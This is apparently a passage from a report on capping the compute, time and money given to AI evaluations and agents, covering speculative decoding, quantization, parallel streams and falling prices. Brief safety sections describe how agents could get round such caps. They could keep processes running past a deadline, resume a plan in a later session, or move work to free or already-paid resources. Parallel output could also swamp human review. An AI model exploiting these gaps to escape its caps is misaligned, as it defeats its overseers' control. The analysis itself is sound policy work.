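DatologyAI estimates costs for an Nvidia H100, an AI chip that can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory. A 4B model stored at two bytes per weight takes up 8 billion bytes, so reading the weights for each pass takes at least 2.4 milliseconds. At the chip's peak rate of roughly a quadrillion operations per second, the arithmetic would take less than a hundredth of a millisecond, so the arithmetic units are idle for more than 99% of the pass.

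During prefill, the chip uses each weight for many tokens at once, so at the peak rate the 4B model could process a 1,000-token prompt in about 8 milliseconds. Generating 1,000 tokens for a single user would take about the same number of operations but at least 2.4 seconds, which is 300 times as long.

Providers recover some of the idle time by batching, or generating tokens for many users in the same pass. The chip then reads each weight from memory only once for the whole batch. At DatologyAI's assumed price of $2.50 an hour for the chip, a million tokens from the 4B model cost about $1.66 with one user and under 3 cents with 64. Each user's tokens take the same number of operations in both cases. The saving shrinks in long conversations because the chip also has to read each user's key-value cache, which the others can't share.

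DatologyAI reports that the ratios between its models' costs in dollars match the ratios in FLOPs. They match because it assumes the same batch size and two bytes per weight for every model and ignores the key-value cache, so both cost and operations are proportional to parameters times output tokens. The match would disappear if one provider used larger batches than another or stored its weights in fewer bits.

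### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic capacity. A small, fast draft model writes several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would read a prompt. The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one token of its own. Under the standard rule for accepting drafts, each possible text is as likely as if the large model had written every token itself.

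Suppose the draft model writes four tokens at a time and the large model accepts each one with probability 0.7, as long as it has accepted the ones before. In each pass, the large model processes five positions (the last existing token and the four drafts). The pass produces only the large model's replacement token if it rejects the first draft, and five tokens if it accepts all four. The average is 1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴, or about 2.8 tokens per pass.

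Ordinary decoding processes one position for each token it writes. Here the large model processes five positions for every 2.8 tokens, so it does about 1.8 times as many operations, plus the draft model's work. But it makes only 36% as many passes. Because most of each pass is spent waiting for memory, a pass over five positions takes barely longer than a pass over one, and the user gets the answer sooner.

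The overhead also depends on the text. Predictable text is easier to draft. At an acceptance rate of 90%, the large model would gain 4.1 tokens per pass and do only 1.2 times as many operations as usual. A cap on the chip's operations would therefore allow more output on predictable tasks than on unusual ones.

It would also give providers a reason to serve customers more slowly. At an acceptance rate of 70%, turning on speculative decoding would use up the part of the budget that goes on writing almost twice as fast, without improving the answers. In a comparison with another provider's model served by ordinary decoding, a model served this way would have to stop sooner for reasons unrelated to its ability.

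### Whether a 4-bit operation is one FLOP

Quantization means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, usually with a small loss of accuracy. A 70B model takes up 140 billion bytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 billion at 4 bits. If fetching weights is what limits the chip's speed, each pass can then run up to four times as fast.

The number of operations may not change. In one common method, the chip converts each 4-bit weight back to 16 bits just before multiplying, so it does the same multiplications as before, plus some conversion work. In other methods, the chip multiplies the shorter numbers directly, which is faster. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

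Strictly speaking, a FLOP is an operation on floating-point numbers, which store a value and a scale much as scientific notation does. Some 4-bit formats are floating-point and others are integer. If a cap counted only floating-point operations, a developer could keep most operations from counting toward it by switching to integer arithmetic.

Existing rules about computation treat precision differently, though none concerns inference on a single task. The EU's AI Act defines a floating-point operation without distinguishing levels of precision, so a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. Read literally, the definition excludes integer operations. California's law counts "integer or floating-point operations", with no adjustment for precision. American export controls on AI chips rate a chip by multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a 4-bit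 operation counts for a quarter of a 16-bit one.

The export rule's weighting suits its purpose of comparing chips that work at different precisions. In an inference cap, the same weighting would let a developer quantize a model to 4 bits and get four times as many operations. This would be an easy way to loosen the cap if the model lost only a little accuracy. Counting every multiplication and every addition as one operation, whatever the format, avoids both this problem and the loophole for integers. However, two runs with the same count can then differ considerably in speed and energy use.

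### Nominal operations

A tester can avoid most of these complications by capping the operations given by a formula instead of those the chip performs. The tester calculates 2N + 4LDt for each new token the model reads and each token it writes, adds up the results, and stops the run when the total reaches the limit. This total, measured in nominal FLOPs, is the same whether or not the server had a cache, used a draft model or stored the weights in 4 bits.

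All of the studies above use nominal FLOPs, which they calculate from parameter and token counts. None reports a measurement of what the chips did. This is a strength when comparing models, because the results don't depend on how well a laboratory set up its servers.

But the studies' formulas differ in what they include. Lalan and colleagues count the whole prompt again at every iteration, with no reduction for text that a cache could hold. On the harder of their two benchmarks, they get 3,584 trillion operations per iteration, equivalent to 25,600 tokens on a 70B model. Each iteration's prompt includes the program that the system is testing, so counting only new text would give a lower figure from the second iteration onwards.

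DatologyAI makes the opposite choice and counts only output. Its 4B model, which gives answers of about 30 tokens, needs 0.41 trillion operations per correct answer. Qwen3.5-4B, which writes about 1,284 tokens per answer, needs 14.58 trillion, or 35 times as many, for nearly the same accuracy. Both models also have to read an image and a question. If these took 500 tokens, counting them would cut the ratio from 35 to about 3. Leaving out the input therefore favours DatologyAI's own model. The company calls its ratio conservative because it also leaves out attention, which favours the wordier model, but leaving out the input probably matters more. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in the result because it sells data curation, the method it credits for the short answers.

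A larger omission affects *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which compares ways of spending extra computation on mathematics problems in 55 languages. In one method, a 1.5B model wrote several answers and a 72B verifier model picked the best. In another, a 1.5B model trained for long reasoning worked on a single answer up to a set length. At FLOPs budgets the paper calculated as equal, the two methods scored almost the same, 35.8 and 35.2.

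Son and colleagues calculate about 6.1 trillion operations for two answers averaging 921 tokens each, and they match this with 2,048 tokens of reasoning. But their formula counts only about two tokens' worth of verifier work per answer. A 72B model does about 133 trillion operations to read 921 tokens. Including this for both answers raises the total to about 270 trillion, enough for the reasoning model to write some 90,000 tokens. The reasoning model might not have used that many tokens well, but the experiment doesn't show that the two methods are equally good at equal computation.

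A nominal cap therefore needs a rule about what counts, and a sensible rule is to include any computation that can change the quality of the answer. The formula can leave out the rejected drafts in speculative decoding because they can't affect quality. Extra attempts and the verifier that chooses among them both count, even when the system discards most of the attempts, because choosing the best one can improve the answer.

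Even with such a rule, nominal FLOPs lack some of the advantages of counting operations. For a single model with short contexts, a nominal cap is a token cap multiplied by a constant. Ten million tokens on a 70B model and 1.4 quintillion nominal FLOPs are the same limit, and in both cases someone has to decide which tokens count. The formula improves on a token count when models differ in size or contexts are long. But a tester needs to know N, L and D to use it, and the developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish them.

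The formula also misses any computation its terms don't describe, such as extra loops through the same layers for a single token. Because it doesn't track the work the chips perform, a tester can't check it directly against a hardware counter. In the 100-turn example, a server without a cache would perform 42 times the nominal number of operations. An evaluator comparing two models can accept that gap, because the extra work doesn't help the model. Someone who wants to limit the chips or electricity a task uses would have to cap the operations performed instead, even though that count varies with caching and speculative decoding.

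## The case for limiting time, and what parallel work does to it

Elapsed time is easier to cap than nominal FLOPs. To cap FLOPs, a tester must know the model's parameter count and shape, but a time limit only requires starting a clock when the task begins and stopping the run when the time is up. This works even if the provider keeps the model's size and reasoning secret, because customers can still measure how long they wait.

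A time limit also covers tool use. If an agent spends twenty minutes compiling a program, the model writes no tokens and does no arithmetic during that time, but the twenty minutes still count against the limit. A time limit also covers helpers, provided that whoever enforces it can stop them all. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, an order that expired at 1 p.m. would stop the extra broomsticks along with the first one.

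A time limit's main safety benefit is that it bounds how long a system can act before someone checks on it. Suppose a company lets an agent work on its servers for 30 minutes, after which an engineer must approve the next 30. If the agent starts doing something harmful in the first minute, it can continue for at most 29 more.

Time limits can apply to people as well as machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a corporate network. No model it tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester could give a person and a model 20 hours each and compare their progress, but couldn't limit a person to 30 million tokens.

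### Timed contests and timeouts

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives students four and a half hours on each of two days, with three problems a day. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, but took up to three days on some of them. In 2025, the company's Gemini Deep Think solved five within the students' time limit. This was a real advance, but the model and the students didn't necessarily have similar resources. Google described the model as exploring many possible solutions at once, and the time limit didn't restrict how many.

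Some benchmarks for AI agents also set their limits in time, like TerminalBench, which allows at most 3.3 hours. McFadyen and colleagues capped their runs in tokens and used a clock only to catch calls that took too long. They allowed 90 minutes per model call and repeated any run that went over, so a call that hung couldn't lower a model's score. They also warn that when scores stop rising with larger budgets, the cause may be a timeout rather than a limit of the model.

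A timed score therefore measures the model and the service together. The same model does better on a fast server than on a slow one, so a tester needs to know how much speeds vary.

### What sets the speed of one stream

A single stream of tokens is slow because the model can't start the next token until it has finished the last. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, presents a mathematical model of how fast a provider can generate one stream and what that speed costs.

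Decoding goes faster if a provider splits the model's weights among several chips, so that each one reads only a part of them from memory. But the chips then have to combine their partial results about four times in every layer, and each exchange takes time even when there is little data to send. In Erdil's simple version of the model, the time per token for short contexts is

8Lh(√G − 1) + R/G

where G is the number of chips, L is the number of layers, h is the time for a message to pass between neighbouring chips (about a microsecond), and R is the time one chip would need to read all the weights. The square root appears because the most efficient way to divide the weights has about √G chips taking part in each exchange.

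For Llama 3 70B on Nvidia's H100 chips, L is 80 and R is about 42 milliseconds. The formula gives these speeds:

| Chips | Time exchanging results | Time reading weights | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 ms | 21.2 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 162 |

Beyond about 26 chips, adding more makes the stream slower. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of the work, explains that without these delays a provider could quadruple the speed for every doubling of the cost per token, indefinitely.

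Larger models are slower even when the provider picks the best number of chips. At that number, the time per token is roughly 3(4Lh)^(2/3) × R^(1/3). Reading time R grows in proportion to the parameter count N, and the number of layers L grows roughly as N^(1/4). The first factor therefore grows roughly as N^(1/6) and the second as N^(1/3), so the time per token grows roughly as N^(1/2). A model with four times the parameters takes about twice as long per token.

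Erdil checks this rule against the best speeds that Google researchers reported for three sizes of its PaLM model. The 8-billion-parameter version took 4 milliseconds per token, so the square-root rule predicts 11 milliseconds for the 62B version and 33 for the 540B version. The measured times were 13 and 32, a good match for such a simple formula. The rule covers only dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

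Because the time per token grows with the square root of the parameter count, a model with four times the parameters writes half as many tokens in the same hour. Each token takes four times the arithmetic, so the larger model does about twice as many operations. A time limit therefore gives larger models more computation, but less than a token limit would, since the same number of tokens would allow four times as many operations.

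### Paying for speed

Providers rarely run a model as fast as they could, because the fastest setup gives up the savings from batching. To speed up each stream, a provider has to use more chips or serve fewer users at once.

Erdil's full model also accounts for limited network capacity, the fixed time it takes to start each operation, and speculative decoding. For Llama 3.1 405B, an economical setup uses 8 chips to serve 58 users at 61 tokens per second each, for $1.31 per million tokens. The fastest setup uses 48 chips to serve one user at 122 tokens per second. At Erdil's price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $219 per million tokens, so doubling the speed makes each token about 170 times as expensive. This is the extreme end of the curve, and a provider can get part of the speedup for much less.

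AI companies now sell this choice to their customers. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from the same model, at a higher price. The fast version of Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times the normal rate when Anthropic first offered it in February 2026 (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's *Fast mode* describes a similar product as up to 2.5 times faster.

Much larger increases came later in the year. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs on Cerebras chips and generates up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. In October, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reported a speed-up of up to 8 times for OpenAI's newer flagship model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

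| Service | Model | Claimed maximum speed-up | Standard-speed writing that fits in one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fast mode | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.5 times | 2.5 hours |
| OpenAI, Fast mode | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.5 times | 2.5 hours |
| OpenAI, Ultrafast | GPT-6 Astra | 8 times | 8 hours |
| OpenAI, Ultrafast | GPT-5.6 Sol | 14 times | 14 hours |

A company can also gain speed by shrinking the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), for example, presents a small coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens per second. But Cerebras (2026) says its version of Sol differs from the standard one only in hardware, with the same weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings. Its chip is an entire silicon wafer, with 44 billion bytes of memory next to the processing cores. Together, the cores can read 21 quadrillion bytes per second, more than 6,000 times the rate of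 an H100. Sol is too large for one wafer, so Cerebras puts successive layers on different wafers and passes each token's intermediate results from one wafer to the next. This avoids much of the data exchange that slows down groups of ordinary chips.

Whole tasks speed up less than the writing does. Cerebras reports that Sol finished a sample of professional tasks 5.6 times faster in Ultrafast mode, and questions from Humanity's Last Exam 6.9 times faster. If the writing was 14 times as fast, it must have taken about 88% of the original time on the professional tasks, and tools, reading and other delays took the rest. These are a vendor's figures for matched samples of work, so they may overstate the gain. But even if the true gain is half as large, two testers who run the same model for an hour at different speeds could get quite different scores.

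On TerminalBench, an agent running 5.6 times faster than usual could fit more than 18 hours of its ordinary work into the 3.3-hour limit. A tester can reduce this problem by specifying the service as well as the time, for example "one hour at standard speed". But standard speed also changes, so the same time limit gradually allows more work. Erdil estimates that each new generation of Nvidia's chips has raised the speed at a given cost by around 25%.

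### A hundred streams in the same hour

Differences in speed are a smaller problem than differences in the number of streams. One stream at 100 tokens per second generates 360,000 tokens in an hour, while a hundred such streams running in parallel generate 36 million in the same time.

Running a hundred streams at once is easy because providers' machines already do it. In Erdil's economical setup for Llama 3 70B, seven H100s serve 136 streams at once, each at 107 tokens per second. These streams normally belong to different customers. If one customer took all of them, each stream would run as fast as before, and the machine would generate about 52 million tokens in an hour, for about $14 of chip time at Erdil's prices.

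The gains from parallel streams and faster generation also multiply. A standard stream of GPT-5.6 Sol generates about 54 tokens per second, a fourteenth of Ultrafast's 750, or roughly 190,000 tokens in an hour. A hundred Ultrafast streams could produce 270 million in the same hour, about 1,400 times as many. Few customers could get that much capacity today, but a one-hour limit would allow it.

Whether the extra streams help depends on the task. In computer science, the work of a computation, W, is its total number of operations, and its span, S, is the length of the longest chain of operations that must be done in order. With P processors, the computation takes at least as long as the larger of W/P and S.

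Richard Brent showed in 1974 that a good schedule comes close to these limits. Suppose every operation takes one unit of time, and sort the operations into S levels, so that each one needs results only from earlier levels. A level with w operations takes w/P units, rounded up, which is at most (w − 1)/P + 1. Adding up all S levels gives Brent's bound:

time ≤ (W − S)/P + S

Suppose a software project takes one agent 600 minutes, and its longest chain of dependent steps takes 30. The bound guarantees that ten agents can finish within 87 minutes, and a hundred within 36. Even a thousand agents would need at least 30. The bound leaves out the time agents spend dividing up the job and passing on results, so real projects take longer.

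A time limit of T therefore keeps the span below T, but it allows up to P × T of work, and P can be as large as the customer can afford. The project above would take a single agent ten hours. Under a one-hour limit, ten agents might just miss the deadline, but twenty would meet it comfortably.

A time limit is a loose bound even on span, because a faster service fits more steps into each minute. In an hour, Sol could write a chain of at most about 190,000 tokens at standard speed or 2.7 million in Ultrafast mode.

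### What more streams can't replace

Some computations have almost no part that can run in parallel. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a very large number, and repeating this a million times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, and nobody knows a general shortcut that works without the prime factors of the divisor. Cryptographers use this to make time-lock puzzles, which a person with a thousand computers can't solve much sooner than a person with one. Guessing a four-digit code is the opposite, since ten thousand people with copies of the lock need only one try each.

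Language models face the same limit. A standard model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a long chain of dependent steps has to run across many tokens, with later tokens using the results of earlier ones. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that many important problems, including multi-step reasoning, need such chains, and that adding parallel computation can't replace them. The argument relies on conjectures in complexity theory that most researchers believe but nobody has proved.

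Serial work can also be far more effective than independent attempts. A corridor might have twenty forks in a row, each with two doors, one of which leads to a dead end. An explorer who turns back at dead ends gets through after opening at most 40 doors. If explorers choose doors at random and give up at the first dead end, only about one in a million gets through.

In *Let Me Think! A Long Chain-of-Thought Can Be Worth Exponentially Many Short Ones*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) show that for some problems about whether points in a network are connected, it takes exponentially many short chains of reasoning to match a single long one.

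These results apply to problems chosen because they are hard to split, and to attempts that don't communicate. Two explorers who share what they find can try both doors at every fork and get through in twenty rounds, which is faster than one explorer alone. Adding more explorers can't reduce the number of rounds below twenty. For a real task, the number of streams that would help has to be found by experiment.

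### Splitting a fixed budget

The best recent evidence comes from the token study by McFadyen and colleagues, who reanalysed their runs to see what happens when several attempts share one budget. They compared a single run that had the whole budget with two, five or ten independent runs that each had an equal part. A set of runs counted as a success if any of them succeeded. The following results are for one run and ten runs at each benchmark's full budget:

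| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs, a tenth of the budget each | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million tokens |

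Splitting the budget helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model only answers questions. On the other three benchmarks, the model works in an environment that keeps its state, such as a set of files it edits and tests. Each new run has to start from the beginning, and a tenth of the budget may not be enough to make useful progress. This is why ten runs beat one on these benchmarks only when the total budget reached millions of tokens.

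The gains in the table are partly due to the scoring. When ten runs give ten different answers to an exam question, someone has to pick the right one. A programmer can run tests to choose, but a doctor choosing among ten pieces of medical advice has no such check. In a small pilot, a language model could often pick the best of several answers on some benchmarks, so the problem may be manageable.

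Single runs also tended to stop before using their full budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer. Ten fresh starts could use tokens that one run would have left unused, so part of the gain may come from using more of the budget rather than from dividing it.

Newer models gained less from parallel runs on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. This evidence is weak because it comes from six models and only twelve FrontierMath problems, but it fits the theory that the better a model uses a long run, the more it loses when the run is cut short.

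McFadyen and colleagues kept the total number of tokens fixed, so every additional run made the others shorter. Under a time limit, every run gets the full hour, so their result doesn't show that parallel work is becoming less of a problem for time limits. Ten full-length runs include the one the tester would have had anyway, so the chance that at least one succeeds can't be lower than with a single run. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task in an hour and the attempts are independent, ten attempts raise the chance to 89%.

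### Agents that divide a job

Independent attempts are the crudest way to use many streams, because each stream does the whole task. Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, can instead split a task among up to 100 subagents, which are additional model instances that each do one part. Moonshot reports that this completes tasks up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent.

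A speed-up of 4.5 is far below 100. If the best case used all 100 subagents and the total work stayed the same, Brent's bound implies that at least a fifth of the work was in a single chain of dependent steps or that the agents lost time coordinating. More likely, most tasks need only a few subagents. The total work may also have gone up, since each subagent needs its own instructions and must read its own material, and the time saved doesn't measure any increase in computation.

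Moonshot's training method shows how a limit on time can encourage this kind of substitution. When Moonshot trained its model to coordinate subagents, it counted only the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest subagent at each stage. This count measures span, so the model could lower it by moving work from the main chain to parallel subagents. Moonshot wanted this because it makes the product faster. A developer whose system had to meet a one-hour limit would have the same reason to train it this way.

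### What can happen before the deadline

A time limit works well against dangers that need a long chain of events, because running more agents doesn't speed up some of the steps. If a harmful plan depends on a person answering an email the next morning, or on a laboratory culture growing for two days, the system can't finish it within an hour. The limit also gives people a chance to notice a mistake before the system has done a day's work that relies on it. The limit only works if the software ends every process the agent started when time runs out, and if the agent can't resume the plan in its next session.

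Time limits are less effective against dangers that come from doing many things at once. An agent that tries stolen passwords on ten thousand accounts, or sends a tailored fraudulent message to each of ten thousand people, can work on all the targets in parallel. The whole operation then takes only as long as a single attempt, perhaps a few minutes, so shortening the limit from a day to an hour would do little to prevent it.

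Parallel work also weakens the review that the time limit is supposed to allow. At about three-quarters of a word per token, the 36 million tokens from a hundred streams are about 27 million words. A person reading 250 words per minute would need 1,800 hours to read them, about a year of full-time work. The reviewer sees the output after an hour but can check only a tiny sample of it, and must leave the rest unread or rely on another AI system to read it.

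The obvious solution is to limit the number of streams as well. Ten streams at 100 tokens per second can produce at most 3.6 million tokens in an hour, whatever the task. But at 750 tokens per second, the same two limits allow 27 million, so whoever sets the limits also has to fix the speed.

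## The case for limiting money, and what falling prices do to it

A limit on money covers both speed and the number of parallel streams, because customers pay for both. With $10, a user can run one agent for a long time or a hundred agents for a short time. If the price per token is the same for every agent, the $10 buys the same number of tokens either way, and a faster service uses it up sooner.

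A dollar budget can also combine resources that have no other unit in common. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens with an expensive model ($5), has a cheap model read a million tokens ($0.30), makes 50 paid database searches ($0.50) and rents a chip for two hours ($4). The total is $9.80. A token cap would leave out the chip rental, and a FLOP cap would leave out the searches.

Users already think in money when they decide whether a task is worth doing. A company that loses $200 a day to a software fault can decide to spend $10 to fix it without knowing what a token is.

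For safety, a money limit helps most if it covers everything the agent buys. An agent with $10 can't rent a thousand chips for a day or pay someone to work for a week. But free trials, the user's own laptop and servers the company has already paid for cost nothing extra, so the agent can move work to them without using up its limit.

### Comparing an agent with a person

A budget in dollars, unlike one in tokens or FLOPs, can be compared with what a person would charge for the same work. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that forecasts about AI doing increasingly long tasks leave out what the work costs. He estimates that over seven years, model size grew by a factor of about 4,000 and the number of tokens generated per task by a factor of about 100,000. The cost of the best performance may therefore also have grown exponentially.

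In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed comparing the two costs using an agent's expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which the agent and a person make the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

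To estimate what human progress costs, METR interviewed two of the most active contestants. Six of their contributions had taken about 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, which is about 14 hours per 1% speedup. METR also had a language model estimate the hours from the code changes, then corrected its estimates, which were too low. METR settled on about 16 hours per 1% speedup. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

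METR then had six models try to beat a record from March 2026. Each run could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the chips for its experiments. When METR retested the results, the improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the highest, and it had made training about 1.5% faster by the end of its run.

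Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a cap on the models' tokens would not have limited most of the spending. METR thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully because they always had 32 chips available.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimate for human work. If a 1% gain took only $1,000 of human work, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if it took $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. METR also counted the cost of chips for the agents but not for the people. This omission matters little here, since one contestant had spent about $3,000 on chips over 18 contributions, or roughly $170 each.

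The right cap is also lower than the expenditure horizon. At $3,300, Opus 4.8 and a person have made the same total progress, but by then the agent's progress has been slow for some time. A sensible user would switch to a person earlier, once another dollar spent on the agent buys less improvement than a dollar spent on a person. If agents ever stop falling behind people at large budgets, the horizon will no longer exist.

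### Scores with a price attached

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, plots each system's score against its cost per task. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% at about $20 per task, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the larger run at about $3,000 per task. The scores alone would show the 12-point gain but not the added cost. ARC Prize estimated that a person would solve one of these puzzles for about $5.

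These costs can be quite uncertain. OpenAI hadn't published a price for o3 when ARC Prize tested it. ARC Prize later decided that another OpenAI model's price was a better guide and raised its estimate for the larger run to about $30,000 per task, though the amount of computation in the run hadn't changed.

A score and a cost can also be combined into one number. Erol and colleagues, in *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), divide the average cost of one attempt, C, by the probability that it succeeds, R:

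cost-of-pass = C / R

If attempts are independent, a model needs 1/R of them on average to get one success, so the cost-of-pass is the expected cost of a correct answer. A model that costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time has a cost-of-pass of $2. One that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $3.75, so the weaker model is cheaper per correct answer. The same formula works for a person's fee.

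A cap changes this comparison because it limits the number of attempts. With a budget of B dollars, a model gets n = B/C attempts, rounded down, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − R)^n. With $2, the weaker model gets four attempts and has a 68% chance of success, while a single attempt with the stronger model costs more than $2. With $10, both have a chance above 99%. These figures assume that checking whether an answer is correct costs nothing.

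### Three prices

All these costs go out of date as prices fall. "The price of AI" can also mean what customers pay for tokens, what providers pay for the chips that perform the operations, or what it costs to reach the level of performance users usually want, such as passing a particular exam.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for AI models and found that the price of a token from the same model fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The average price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year, but those models were also getting better. Using benchmark scores to estimate each model's capability, Zhu found that the price of a token at a given capability fell by about 40% a year, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 59%.

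To estimate how the price of an operation falls, Gundlach and colleagues cite Epoch AI and assume that chips of a given performance get about 30% cheaper each year. But the cited estimate is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, which would mean that an operation gets only 23% cheaper. Both figures describe chip prices, and providers don't have to pass the savings on.

The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen much faster. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, finds that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, explain that this figure is based on the lowest cost of reaching a score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess.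 They compare the decline to the price of a new car falling from $50,000 to $296 in two years.

*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) recounts a more extreme example from the report. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, at a cost of about $0.30 per question. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 per question. The price fell roughly 80-fold per year, six times the average rate in the report.

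Gundlach and colleagues find that prices fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold per year, between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute about 3-fold per year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper chips and stronger competition. Their estimate for software engineering comes from only 13 data points and is compatible with no fall.

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how fast prices fall differ partly because some price tokens and others price whole tasks. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* describes an earlier finding that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. For some levels of performance, the earlier estimates were that prices fell by a factor of hundreds per year. Gundlach and colleagues got lower numbers partly because they priced whole benchmark runs. Newer reasoning models write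 more tokens, so the cost of a task can fall more slowly than the price of a token.

The level of performance matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold per year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A 1.7-fold fall is a fall of 41% a year, almost exactly Zhu's figure. Zhu's index covers every benchmarked model on sale, including many that are far from the best, which makes Zhu's lower number easier to reconcile with the others.

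Prices also fall unevenly over time. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a Turkish newspaper article about the Epoch report, the price of a given score fell by 66% per quarter at first but by only 32% per quarter after two years, a slowdown from about 75-fold to about 5-fold per year. On some tests, the price stayed flat for a long time and then suddenly dropped. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models entered the data, and the index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

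Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that Epoch's data begin in 2023, so its five-year comparison with other technologies relies on extrapolation. Zhu's work gives another reason to be cautious about the price of reaching a fixed score. Six of the nine benchmarks Zhu could check behaved differently for newer models, in a way that suggests some test questions had leaked into training data. A cheap new model might match an older model's benchmark score without being as good at real work.

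None of this shows how the cost of a finished task has changed across the whole market. The first version of Zhu's paper reported a result, but a later version withdrew it because the data couldn't show whether the cost had risen or fallen. The data covered only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch identified as the cheapest way to reach some score, so they don't contradict Epoch's figure either.

### What $10 buys later

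The table shows how much $10 would be worth later, in dollars of the first year, if each of these trends continued.

| What the user wants to buy | Fall in price per year | $10 after one year | $10 after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens from the same model | 7% | $10.70 | $11.50 |
| Operations | 30% | $14.30 | $20.40 |
| Tokens from a model of equal capability | 40% | $16.70 | $27.80 |
| A fixed benchmark score, slower estimate | 5-fold | $50 | $250 |
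| A fixed benchmark score, Epoch's estimate | 13-fold | $130 | $1,690 |

After two years, a $10 cap meant to limit arithmetic would allow about twice as many operations. If the cap was meant to limit what a system can achieve, it would loosen far more, because the system could then do with $10 what took $1,690 at the start. If a $10 cap is safe because a dangerous task costs $500, it would stop being safe in less than two years at Epoch's rate.

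The opposite happens to a tester who always uses the best model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold per year, because those models are larger and reason for longer. Even at the slower rate, a run that costs $10 today would cost $30 in a year and $90 in two, so a $10 cap would stop the best models earlier each year. Holding cost constant also makes progress look slower. On GPQA Diamond, scores among the best-value models improved only about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for cost.

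### Different prices on the same day

The same model can have several prices even on a single day. One model in Zhu's price data had three at its release, from the developer and from resellers. Zhu also notes that customers can pay less than the list price through discounts for caching, batch processing or promising to buy a certain amount, but the public record doesn't show how much they save.

Batch processing, in which the customer agrees to wait up to a day for answers, costs half the normal price at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 launched at six times the normal price, so $10 bought twelve times as many tokens in batch mode as in fast mode, provided the model was available in both. Some providers have also charged less at quiet times. In 2025, DeepSeek charged 75% less for its R1 model at night, Beijing time.

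For agents, the discount for cached input has a large effect on the bill. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* breaks down the cost of a coding agent's runs at the list prices of Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI. At the lowest effort setting, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) gives these shares:

| Type of token | Share of tokens | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 6.6% | 19.6% |
| Cached input | 89.9% | 26.8% |
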